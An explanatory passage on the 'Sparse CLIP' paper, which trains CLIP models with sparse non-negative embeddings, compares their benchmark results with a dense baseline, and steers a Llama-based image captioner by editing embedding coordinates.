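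### Making CLIP sparse from the start

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, train a CLIP model whose own embeddings are sparse, without using an SAE. In the final layer of each encoder, they set negative values to zero and widen the output by a factor of 72, to 55,296 coordinates. They keep the contrastive loss and use no decoder, so each coordinate serves as a latent.

These changes favour both sparsity and shared coordinates. When no coordinate is negative, two embeddings have a similarity of zero only if they have no active coordinate in common, so the model can separate mismatched pairs by giving them different active coordinates. A true pair needs a high similarity, so its embeddings must share active coordinates. If the model used coordinate 12 for dogs in images and coordinate 88 for dogs in captions, neither would add to the similarity between a dog photograph and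 its caption. An SAE trained only to reconstruct embeddings is not penalised for splitting a concept this way.

Qin and colleagues trained two sparse versions of a large model, one sparser than the other, on 2.2 billion image–text pairs and compared both with a dense baseline. The scores are percentages.

| | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
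| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| COCO, caption to image | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| COCO, image to caption | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Average classification accuracy held up, but retrieval got worse as sparsity increased, so the claim that sparsity comes "without accuracy loss" is true only of some tasks. Qin and colleagues suspect that retrieval suffers because the sparse models concentrate on an image's main subject, while COCO captions tend to mention several things. If so, background concepts like grass may be even harder to find in these embeddings than in ordinary CLIP. The wider layer also adds 14 per cent to the image encoder's parameters, so Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from size.

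Qin and colleagues repeated Papadimitriou and colleagues' analysis on the sparser model and found that most coordinates were active on both images and text, which they show in a plot without giving a percentage. The pattern was already present after 1 per cent of training, although individual coordinates later changed meaning. One went from red fruit and assorted creatures to rose hips and then to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. The images and words for a coordinate were usually related, but they did not always represent the same concept. A "British" coordinate was most active on pictures of currency, buildings and food, and on the names of cities. Co-occurrence can detect only that these things appear together in the world and on the web.

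The researchers connected the sparser image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B to make a model that generates text. To steer it, they used the text encoder to find the coordinates most active for a word, then changed those coordinates in the image's embedding. In one example, this changed "dog" to "cat" in the model's description. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the answers generally moved away from the true label and towards a randomly chosen one. Editing one or two coordinates worked best. Stronger edits to more coordinates often produced abnormally long answers.

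This is good evidence that coordinates found through words have the intended effect on images, even in a generative model. But the shared coordinates are in the image encoder, not in the layers of Llama, and the encoder had to learn them from scratch. They don't necessarily correspond to the concepts in an ordinary CLIP model or in the language model that receives the encoder's output.
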